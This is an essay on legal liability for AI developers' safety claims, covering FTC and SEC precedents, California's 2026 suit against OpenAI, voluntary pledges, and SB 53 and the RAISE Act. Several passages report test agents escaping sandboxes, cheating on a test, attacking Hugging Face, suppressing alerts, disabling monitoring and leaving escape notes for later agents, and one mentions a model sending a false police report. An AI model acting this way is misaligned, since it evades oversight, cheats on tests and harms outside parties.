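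Zoom made a more technical false claim. It advertised "end-to-end" encryption for its video meetings, which means that only the participants can decrypt them. The FTC alleged in 2020 that Zoom kept keys that could have given it access to the content of customers' meetings. That made the claim false whether or not anyone at Zoom ever listened. Zoom had already conceded that it used the phrase differently from most people, but it denied any intent to deceive. AI developers run a similar risk with words such as "sandbox" and "isolated", because specialists expect them to have definite meanings.

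In January 2025, the FTC alleged that GoDaddy, which hosts websites for millions of small businesses, had misled them about its security. The FTC also alleged that GoDaddy had failed to log and monitor security events adequately or to separate its shared servers from less secure systems. Intruders broke in several times between 2019 and 2022. AI developers can fail in very similar ways during testing, where they have to record what their agents do and keep them away from other people's computers.

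All three companies settled. In each case the FTC compared what the company said with what it did. The agency has acknowledged that perfect security does not exist and that a breach alone does not show a company broke the law. If a company with weak security has made no false claims about it, the FTC has to argue unfairness instead of deception, as it did against the laboratory LabMD. It argued both against the hotel group Wyndham.

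### SolarWinds and the statement on its website

A court has considered security claims more closely in a case about investors. SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. In 2020 it emerged that hackers working for Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in updates to one of its products. As many as 18,000 customers downloaded the updates. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the federal securities laws, sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023.

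The SEC relied heavily on a "Security Statement" that SolarWinds put on its website for customers. The statement said that the company limited employees' access to what their jobs required and enforced strong passwords. The SEC alleged that SolarWinds routinely gave employees administrator rights, and that one password was "solarwinds123". It also cited an internal presentation in which Brown said the company's critical assets were in a "very vulnerable state".

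In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan let the fraud claims based on the Security Statement proceed. He found the SEC had adequately alleged that the statement was false about access controls and passwords. SolarWinds had written the statement for customers, but investors could read it on the public website, so it could mislead them too.

Engelmayer dismissed most of the other claims, including those about SolarWinds's risk warnings and its first report of the attack. He held that the company's statements promoting its commitment to security in press releases, blog posts and podcasts were puffery. An AI developer therefore takes a greater legal risk when it lists the controls on its test environment than when its chief executive says how much the company cares about safety. Unfortunately, that gives developers an incentive to be vague, although customers who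 ask for details may not accept vague answers.

The surviving claims depended on the difference between the statement and the company's practice, which existed long before anyone discovered the attack, so the SEC did not need to show that weak passwords had let the Russians in.

In November 2025, the SEC permanently dropped the whole case, saying that its decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. Other judges may follow Engelmayer's reasoning, but they don't have to. His ruling decided only that the SEC's allegations were good enough to proceed, and the SEC never proved at trial that the Security Statement was false.

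### The escape from OpenAI's test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well agents powered by GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could attack vulnerable software. It ran them without the filters that restrict such behavior in its public products, according to a letter that the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general sent the company. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they found a flaw in the test environment and escaped it.

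About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes traded messages on a shared board as they tried to cheat on the test, and around 700 of them attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers, according to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026). The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved roughly 17,600 actions. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged its part five days later.

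Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI had missed several signs, weeks before the breach, that its models were escaping their test environments. Jackson and Ford date one of the missed signs to late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board. These dates could matter a great deal in court. If OpenAI told the public in April that its sandboxes were secure, it might have had good grounds for believing so, but it would have had much weaker grounds in June.

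### What California alleges

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's for-profit company and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it had appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products, including robust monitoring and sandboxes strong enough to stop models from breaking out and causing damage.

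The complaint alleges that, in practice, OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models, tested them in an environment it should have known was flawed, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state treats this as evidence of "alarming gaps" in monitoring. It also alleges that a swarm of agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

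The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, including the Preparedness Framework, which called for continuous and robust monitoring, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). If OpenAI told the public that it followed the framework while it lacked such monitoring, this part of the case resembles the FTC's allegation that Google broke the advertising code it claimed to follow.

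According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number alone proves little about deception, because it could be a tiny share of OpenAI's test runs and some incidents may have been trivial. The state needs to show when the incidents happened and who knew about them. If employees had recorded 50 of them before July, an assurance that the sandboxes were secure would be very hard to defend. If OpenAI found nearly all of them in a search after the attack, they would be better evidence of poor monitoring than of deception.

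The state says it cannot supply many of these details because OpenAI has withheld them. Bonta announced an investigative subpoena in the fall, as Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reported. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Vinyas (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong who summarized the complaint in *Vinyas's Shortform*, argues that stonewalling, if it happened, would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's public statements about the importance of transparency. (OpenAI had also given the attorney general written safety undertakings when it restructured in 2025.)

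OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), he said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. He also said OpenAI would keep working with Bonta's office on industry standards.

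OpenAI is probably right that other labs share the problem. Days earlier, four nonprofits had sued five AI companies under the same California statute. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges, among other things, that an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. But this is a weak defense against an accusation of deception, because if every lab knew that its agents could escape, OpenAI had more reason not to say that its own couldn't. The argument is more useful against the claim that OpenAI tested its models carelessly, since a court may compare OpenAI's precautions with its rivals'.

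OpenAI's disclosures since July also help the state. Boone notes that the complaint uses OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Other developers may conclude that their own disclosures will be used against them, but a company that hides incidents while advertising strong controls takes a larger risk, as Uber discovered.

### "Fraudulent" practices without fraud

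California brings its deception claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, known as the statute's three prongs. Under the "fraudulent" prong, the state does not have to prove fraud in the ordinary legal sense.

Under the common law, a person who sues for fraud generally has to prove that:

1. the defendant made a false statement of fact;
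2. the defendant knew it was false, or made it recklessly;
3. the defendant meant the plaintiff to rely on it;
4. the plaintiff reasonably did so;
5. the plaintiff suffered a loss as a result.

A practice is fraudulent under the UCL if it is likely to deceive members of the public. In the *Tobacco II Cases* (2009), which concerned cigarette advertising, the California Supreme Court explained that a plaintiff seeking an injunction under the UCL does not have to show that a statement was literally false, that the speaker knew it was false, or that a victim relied on it and lost money. Private plaintiffs must meet extra requirements that do not apply to the attorney general.

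Suppose an OpenAI employee wrote in March that the company's test sandboxes had no route to the internet, after an engineer had told her so in good faith. If the engineer was wrong, a common-law fraud claim would probably fail because nobody lied. The UCL claim could still succeed, because the statement would have misled readers whether or not anyone lied. The state could also challenge a true statement, such as "every test runs in a sandbox", if it gave readers the false impression that the agents could not get out.

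Like the FTC, California courts apply a reasonable-consumer test. In *Lavie v. Procter & Gamble* (2003), a case about advertisements for the painkiller Aleve, an appeals court asked whether a statement would probably mislead a significant portion of the public, or of its target consumers, even if they acted reasonably.

The UCL does not require companies to disclose everything. Another California appeals court held in *Daugherty v. American Honda* (2006) that an omission is actionable if it contradicts something the company said or concerns a fact the company had a duty to disclose. OpenAI's silence about earlier escapes therefore helps the state most when the state can also point to an assurance from OpenAI that the sandboxes worked.

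### What the state wants

Bonta is asking for an injunction against the alleged practices and an order that OpenAI "abate" the public nuisance by fixing its causes. He also wants restitution of money OpenAI obtained through unfair competition, surrender of its profits from such conduct, legal fees, and civil penalties.

The penalties could be trivial or enormous, because the statute does not specify how to count violations when a company publishes a misleading web page. The maximum is $2,500 per violation, and California seeks that amount from each defendant. If a judge counted 40 misleading documents as 40 violations, the two defendants would together owe at most $200,000. If the judge instead counted one violation for each of a million Californians who had read such a document, the combined maximum would be $5 billion.

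California judges have counted violations generously before. In 2022, an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted well over 100,000 communications, such as brochures, as violations and imposed a $1,250 penalty for each. But those communications went to doctors and patients who were deciding whether to use a dangerous product. The same method would be harder to justify for a safety policy that most ChatGPT users never opened, and the UCL requires judges to consider how serious the misconduct was.

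The claim for profits raises a similar difficulty. A 2023 California law allows the attorney general to pursue a company's gains from unfair competition, even when the money did not come from identifiable victims. OpenAI earned nothing directly from the test that led to the attack, so the state would have to connect OpenAI's profits to misleading assurances that brought in customers, or to the money and time the company saved by testing without adequate controls.

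The injunction may matter more than the money if it comes soon enough. A reader who replied to Vinyas doubted the suit would have any effect unless the state asked for a preliminary injunction, which can take effect before trial. OpenAI's models and test methods could change several times before an ordinary case reached judgment.

### Who received the assurances, and when

Bonta told reporters that OpenAI had "misled consumers and the public" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). A company cannot mislead the public with a statement that hardly anyone sees, so to prove this the state will need to identify particular statements and show when they were made and who read them.

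Engelmayer ruled that SolarWinds could not treat its Security Statement as addressed only to customers once it had posted it on a public website. OpenAI would have similar trouble arguing that it wrote the Preparedness Framework only for specialists. Journalists may also repeat a technical assurance to people who would never read the original. Even so, probably few consumers knew before July what OpenAI had said about its test environment. OpenAI could argue that those few were mostly researchers, who knew that sandboxes sometimes fail.

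The dates matter at least as much. OpenAI's web page *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains sandboxes and monitoring to ordinary readers, appeared in November 2026. Even if it is misleading about OpenAI's practices in November, it could not have misled anyone before the July attack. To show deception before the attack, the state needs earlier pages, system cards or interviews. Its best evidence would be a plain assurance given to customers in June, after OpenAI's own team had seen an agent using the message board.

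OpenAI might also argue that its customers did not care how it tested unreleased models, though that would be less convincing about businesses that gave its agents access to their systems. But the UCL does not limit the state to deception of paying customers. The owner of any internet-connected system could read an assurance that dangerous experiments are under control and decide she does not need to prepare for an attack.

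### How specific the assurances were

The complaint's introduction says OpenAI promised "strict control" and "constant oversight", but it presents those words as a summary of OpenAI's statements. The exact wording matters because of cases like *Consumer Advocates v. Echostar* (2003), in which a satellite television company had advertised "crystal clear" video and a seven-day program guide. A California appeals court considered "crystal clear" puffery, but it let the claim about the guide proceed because anyone with the guide could check how many days it covered.

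"Appropriate safeguards" is closer to "crystal clear", because OpenAI can say that reasonable engineers disagree about what is appropriate. "The test environment has no internet access" is like the seven-day guide, and the attack is direct evidence that it was false. "Robust monitoring" falls in between. Engineers could argue about whether a system was robust, but the phrase at least implies that somebody was monitoring the tests in a way that could detect a major attack. By OpenAI's own account its monitoring was partial, and for more than two days the company did not notice that hundreds of its agents were attacking another company.

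The state also has to read OpenAI's promises about its sandboxes fairly. If an agent escapes, the claim "our sandbox prevents escapes" is false, but "we designed our sandbox to prevent escapes" may still be true. The state could challenge the weaker claim by showing that OpenAI knew of flaws and didn't fix them. The Iowa Attorney General's letter quotes news reports that an agent had left notes on how later agents could free themselves from OpenAI's internal constraints, and that monitoring had been disconnected in some earlier tests. If the right people at OpenAI knew about these incidents, its assurances were misleading even in their weaker form.

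The alleged breach of the Preparedness Framework may be harder to prove than it sounds. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute that Fortune reported, and it could now argue that the monitoring requirement did not cover this kind of test. The drawback of that defense is that OpenAI would effectively be telling the public that its most dangerous experiments were outside the rules it advertised.

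### Harm to people who were not deceived

The most awkward feature of California's suit as a deception case is that the best-known victim, Hugging Face, was not a customer who had believed a false claim. The attack would have harmed it just as much if OpenAI had never said anything about safety.

The UCL does not strictly require that the people a statement deceives be the people who suffer. A statement likely to deceive OpenAI's customers is unlawful even if none of them lost anything. There is also some precedent for counting harm to outsiders. When the FTC sued GoDaddy, it cited the risk that intruders would redirect visitors from customers' websites to malicious ones. But GoDaddy's customers were also victims, since the intruders controlled their websites. OpenAI's subscribers suffered no comparable harm from the attack on Hugging Face.

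Part of California's answer is to treat the agents' own behavior as fraudulent. According to Vinyas, the complaint alleges that they got into other organizations' systems by impersonation and with stolen or falsified credentials. This theory makes the attacked organizations the targets of the deception, but it stretches the UCL. The usual test is whether members of the public are likely to be deceived, and a server that accepts a stolen password does not believe anything. A court would also have to attribute the agents' deception to OpenAI, which did not know they were loose. California's computer-crime statute seems to fit a break-in better, but it generally requires the intruder to act knowingly, which creates a similar problem.

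Public nuisance is a better fit. California's Civil Code defines a nuisance to include obstructing the free use of property, and a public nuisance affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state says that the intrusions obstructed property owners and that OpenAI's methods endanger people and businesses with internet-connected devices. For this claim, the state does not have to show that anyone heard or believed OpenAI's assurances.

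OpenAI can reply that its agents broke into particular organizations' systems, not the public's, and that the fear of a future attack on a hospital or power grid is too speculative. The state would answer by pointing to the 80 losses of control. It can also cite *People v. ConAgra* (2017), in which an appeals court held paint companies liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies' marketing was part of that nuisance, whereas OpenAI's alleged wrong is the testing itself, so its public assurances would serve mainly as evidence of what it knew about the risks.

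Other states have focused more on ChatGPT's users. In their letter of August 3, 2026, attorneys general from 15 states said that OpenAI might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They told the company to preserve 11 categories of records and protect whistleblowers, and asked it to stop prompting its models to carry out advanced attacks in internal tests until it could show that it could do so safely. All 15 are Republicans and Bonta is a Democrat, so concern about the attack crosses party lines. But the letter was mostly about dangerous conduct and did not identify any statement that had misled consumers. An attorney general who wanted to bring a deception claim would still have had to find a false assurance.

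Six of the states that signed were among the eight that sued OpenAI on October 14 in the coordinated suits described in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Those suits are mainly about harm to ChatGPT's users. According to Vinyas's comparison, most of the other state suits use the escapes to argue that OpenAI hid from its customers what the incidents implied about the safety of its models. This argument fits deception law more neatly than California's approach, because the state wants to protect the same people who heard the claim. But the state must show that a model's misbehavior in a test without its usual filters is important evidence about the filtered product customers use.

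California's broader approach matters most for the remedy. If the state won only on the UCL's "fraudulent" prong, OpenAI could largely comply by disclosing that it tests dangerous models, that its sandboxes sometimes fail, and that it may not notice a failure for days. That disclosure would end the deception without making Hugging Face any safer. A judge could add conditions to the injunction, such as outside checks on OpenAI's monitoring, but would need to explain why they were necessary to prevent misleading statements. The nuisance claim and the UCL's ban on unfair practices give Bonta a more direct way to make OpenAI test its models differently.

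## Safety pledges made to governments

California's deception claim depends on what OpenAI told the public. AI companies have also made safety promises to governments, mainly to the White House in July 2023 and to the British and South Korean governments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. These promises may be harder to enforce than statements on a company's website, even though they seem more serious, because they are probably not contracts and were not made primarily to consumers.

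### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the White House commitments in July 2023, and nine other companies joined over the following year. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. The companies promised to publish a report on every significant new model the commitments covered, including its limitations and the safety tests they had run. They also promised to have both employees and outsiders attack their models in search of flaws ("red-teaming"), to reward people who report weaknesses, and to limit access to unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to employees who need it. An investigator with a company's records could easily check whether it did each of these things.

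Other pledges are too vague for anyone to easily show that a company broke them. For example, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", but a company could halve its team and still argue that it had empowered the remaining staff. The pledge to prioritize research on societal risks is similarly vague.

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments, and Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined them in February 2025 (MLex, 2025). Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France that month. The text in AGORA's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) requires each framework to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and commits the companies "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep risks below those thresholds. This promise is stronger than any in the White House list.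 But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them, and it may change its approach if it publishes its reasons.

Checking whether signatories met the deadline requires no such judgment. At least six, including Mistral AI and Inflection, had still not published a framework in December 2025, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list by the evaluation group METR. They broke a promise, though that alone does not prove deception.

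### Why the pledges are probably not contracts

A contract generally requires each side to give or promise something in exchange. The White House gave the companies favorable publicity but no money, permission or immunity. It did not promise to hold off on regulation, since its document calls the commitments "only a first step" toward binding obligations. That also weakens a claim of promissory estoppel, under which a court can enforce a promise without an exchange if someone reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result.

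Neither set of pledges names a penalty, a court or an inspector. Fortune (2023) reported that some of the White House commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. A court can award damages for breach of a contract that has no penalty clause, but the government would struggle to quantify its loss from a missing safety report. The word "voluntary" also suggests that neither side meant to create a legal obligation.

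Members of the public would also struggle to enforce these pledges, because an outsider can enforce a contract only if the parties intended to give her that right, and courts rarely find that intent in promises made to a government. In *Martinez v. Socoma* (1974), companies had taken federal money to train and employ residents of East Los Angeles and allegedly failed to do so. The California Supreme Court held that the residents could not sue, because they were only incidental beneficiaries. ChatGPT users have a weaker case, because the residents were at least identified in the program as the people to be hired.

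### The pledges as statements to consumers

Kelley Drye proposed a way around these problems in July 2023. Executives had publicly affirmed the commitments at the White House, and Microsoft, Google and OpenAI had then written about them on their websites. The firm argued that once a company tells the public it will test its models and report their limitations, the FTC can compare that statement with what the company does, much as it did in the Privacy Shield cases. Kelley Drye conceded that the commitments left "wiggle room", but it expected the FTC to read them as an ordinary consumer would, not as a contracts lawyer would.

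The companies would object that the pledges were not addressed to consumers. Few subscribers have read either set, and a company might argue that the Constitution protects statements meant to influence policy. However, the White House publicized its list, in which the companies acknowledge that users "should understand the known capabilities and limitations" of AI systems.

The objection is weaker still when a company repeats the pledge to its customers. A page on Anthropic's website, last updated in July 2026, describes "how we are meeting and working towards our voluntary commitments" and lists the relevant pledges, including those from Seoul, under each topic. "We are meeting" is a statement of fact, although Anthropic could argue that "working towards" means it didn't claim to have met every commitment.

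Loose wording is a more serious problem, even for the promise to publish reports. The White House commitments cover only models "overall more powerful than any currently released models", such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "currently" means July 2023, they cover nearly every major model since. If it means the day of each release, they cover only a model that is the most powerful in the world when it appears, and the developer in second place would not have to publish a report. In April 2025, OpenAI declined to publish a safety report on GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). OpenAI's own reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. That excuse works if "currently" means the day of release, but probably not if it means July 2023. It would not work if OpenAI had simply told customers that it published safety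 reports on its new models.

The administration that obtained the White House pledges has also left office. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody undid the companies' commitments. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" took effect. A company might argue that California's SB 53 now meets that condition, but SB 53 does not cover several of the commitments, such as watermarks for AI-generated images.

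A deception claim depends less on who obtained the pledge than on whether the company still publicly stands by it. By March 2025, Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from its website, according to the Midas Project. The removal would have helped Anthropic argue that it no longer made those promises, but *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (People of Color in Tech, 2025) reports that co-founder Jack Clark then said the company still intended to honor them. The change of administration may matter more to who brings the claim, since an FTC led by Trump's appointees has little political reason to police promises made to Biden.

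Kelley Drye's argument therefore seems right about a few checkable promises that companies still repeat to customers, but it barely applies to the rest of the list.

### How well companies kept the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues tried to measure compliance with the eight White House commitments. They turned 30 phrases from the commitments into yes-or-no tests and applied them to all 16 companies that had signed. A company earned a point for each test if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the phrase described. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and test. They agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

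The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%. It had been the last company to sign, only five months before the cutoff.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper gives the average for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%. Only the lower figure is possible, because the other five companies each passed at most two of the three tests.) They did best on watermarks and similar labels for AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92.2%, but half of the companies got credit despite having no models that produced such content.

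A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a commitment. This is different from a breach, and the researchers acknowledge that companies may have kept commitments without publishing proof. For example, the companies promised to protect their model weights but not to describe the protection publicly, and a company with excellent security might withhold the details to avoid helping thieves. A zero on public reporting is more damaging because the companies did promise to publish that information. OpenAI failed two of the public reporting tests, which covered its model's limitations and appropriate uses.

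High scores are also weak evidence of compliance, because the study bases them on what companies say about themselves. A company that falsely claimed to restrict access to its weights could earn a point, while an honest company that said nothing would get a zero. In a deception case, the first company would be worse off, because only it made a false statement.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

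Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, claiming that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but did not publish a safety report with it. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, contrasted this omission with the pledges Google had made to the White House, in Seoul, and under a voluntary G7 code. Google said that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

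Google gave the model to all its free users. Days later, on April 3, its head of product for Gemini said there was no report because the release was "experimental". Google published a short report 22 days after the release and added a 17-page document with specific test results on April 28, according to TIME. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter that called the delay a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them.

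Google has a reasonable argument from the wording, because neither the White House nor the Seoul pledge sets a date for the report. The lawmakers would answer that people need a safety report when they start using a model, not three weeks later. They asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public gets access, a definition the Seoul text lacks. Calling the release "experimental" is a weaker defense, since the White House commitment applies to "public releases" and Google had given the model to the public. Google would also struggle to argue that the model was not powerful enough to be covered after boasting about its benchmark results.

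In *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, PauseAI, the campaign group that published the letter, accused Google of violating only the "spirit" of its promise to assess risks before deployment, but of explicitly breaking its promise to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in assessments. For months, Google would not say whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had examined the model. Google eventually told TIME that the institute had done so, along with Apollo Research and two other outside groups.

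A regulator might find stronger evidence of deception in Google's defense of its conduct than in the original pledges. In August 2025, a spokesperson said that "as part of our development process" Google's models undergo rigorous safety checks, including by the UK institute, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). But Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after the March release. Many readers would assume that checks in a development process happen before release. Google could reply that it was still developing the model after March, and the regulator would have to show that a comment to journalists mattered to customers.

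### OpenAI's undertakings to California

In 2025, OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a for-profit public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit, and California's attorney general had the power to object. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed that October, OpenAI made commitments and the attorney general agreed in return not to object. The White House commitments involved no such exchange. Disputes over the memorandum go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Delaware's attorney general also secured safety commitments when she completed her own review, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

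When the new corporation's board decides safety and security issues, it must consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority.

Some of these undertakings are also easier for outsiders to check than others. One required that, within a year, at least one director besides the committee's chair serve only on the nonprofit's board. In September 2026, about a month before the deadline, OpenAI had not named one, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned over the restructuring. Proving that directors had considered shareholders' profits would be much harder, because they could describe almost any commercially convenient decision as good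 for the mission. The coalition does report that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models.

The memorandum mostly determines who makes safety decisions, not which precautions they must take. It does not require OpenAI to monitor every test or guarantee that its sandboxes will hold. That may be why California sued over the Hugging Face attack under the UCL and public nuisance law rather than for breach of the memorandum. The memorandum leaves both sides' rights in other litigation intact.

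The attorney general also made his agreement conditional on the accuracy of what OpenAI told him during the review. If OpenAI gave him false information about its safety practices, he could argue that he is free to object, though a court might be reluctant to undo a restructuring completed a year ago.

### Certifications in government contracts

A developer that sells to the federal government can face much larger penalties for a false safety claim. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly makes a false statement to get paid can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Employees who know about the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. In 2022, the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a former employee's allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity rules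 in federal contracts.

If an agency's contract requires outside testing of every model it buys, and the developer certifies that it has done the testing when it has not, the government does not have to show that consumers heard the claim, because the agency is the customer. But it must prove that the developer knew the certification was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, which the FTC does not have to prove. It must also show that the testing mattered to its decision to pay. The Supreme Court called this standard "demanding" in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), and the government would struggle to meet it if the agency kept paying after learning about the missing tests.

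### Pledges as evidence of negligence

Voluntary pledges may also support negligence claims by people who never heard them. To decide whether a defendant took reasonable care, American courts often look to an industry's customs and standards. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry legal weight for this reason. If 16 developers have publicly agreed that a careful company tests its models for dangerous cyber capabilities and secures their weights, a developer that did neither would have trouble arguing that those precautions were unreasonable.

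A company cannot escape liability just by doing what its competitors do. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat's owner for not carrying a working radio receiver, even though most tugs had none, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. A court could similarly decide that developers should monitor every dangerous test, even if none of them had pledged to.

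Hugging Face could use the pledges in this way without claiming that OpenAI's assurances misled it. It would still have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care and that better precautions would have prevented the attack.

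## Laws that forbid false statements about a safety framework

General consumer law applies to AI safety policies only indirectly, and voluntary pledges are hard to enforce. California and New York have therefore passed laws that require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and avoid making false statements about it.

### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. It imposes its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

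A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the developer's risk thresholds, safeguards, and use of outside assessors, and the dangers of using its own models internally. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, which it can do in a system card. It may change the framework, but must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days.

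Catastrophic risk is narrowly defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

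SB 53 bars all frontier developers, large or small, from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making such a statement about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere but careless claim is not exempt.

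Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Large developers can owe penalties for making false statements, breaking their own frameworks, failing to publish required documents or failing to report serious incidents. But the penalty section does not mention smaller frontier developers, so one that lied about catastrophic risk would break the law without owing a penalty under it. According to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee, amendments added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

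### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers amended it in March 2026 to bring it closer to SB 53, and it now has the same $500 million revenue threshold. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original maximums, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

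The act also requires large developers to publish a framework and justify material changes within 30 days. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California (Pao, Brien and Quinn, *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, 2026). The act's ban on false or misleading statements covers all frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

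The most important difference may be that New York has given a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. No California agency has a general power to specify what a framework must contain.

### What a state no longer has to prove

California can enforce SB 53 without showing that a false statement was likely to mislead consumers, which the FTC must show in an ordinary deception case. A false claim about bioweapon safeguards in a letter to a senator could violate the law even if no customer read it. The word "materially" excludes trivial errors, but an error can be material under SB 53 without affecting a purchase. A court would probably ask whether the error gave a seriously wrong picture of the risk.

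The duty to comply also covers promises that a company made sincerely and later broke. Suppose a framework says that outside biologists will test every new model, and the company skips the test once to meet a launch date. A deception claim might fail, but skipping the test would itself violate SB 53.

The state must still prove that a statement was false or misleading, or that the company broke its framework. It must also connect a challenged statement to catastrophic risk. OpenAI might argue that its assurances about test sandboxes concerned everyday security, not a disaster that could kill 50 people. California would reply that the definition of catastrophic risk covers models that evade their developer's control, and depends on the risk rather than the damage an escape caused.

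SB 53 may allow a defense of honest mistake that the UCL does not, which would make a case harder for the state to win. The company's records would help show whether its belief was reasonable. SB 53 requires large developers to let safety staff report dangers anonymously, and to share those reports with officers and directors every quarter. For example, if directors read in May that agents were escaping, they could not easily defend an assurance in June that the agents were contained.

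The good-faith exception covers statements but not conduct, so a developer that breaks its own framework because it honestly misread it has no equivalent excuse.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute under SB 53 began about five weeks after the law took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which reported that the coding model had passed the company's thresholds on all three cybersecurity tests. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model had reached the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out.

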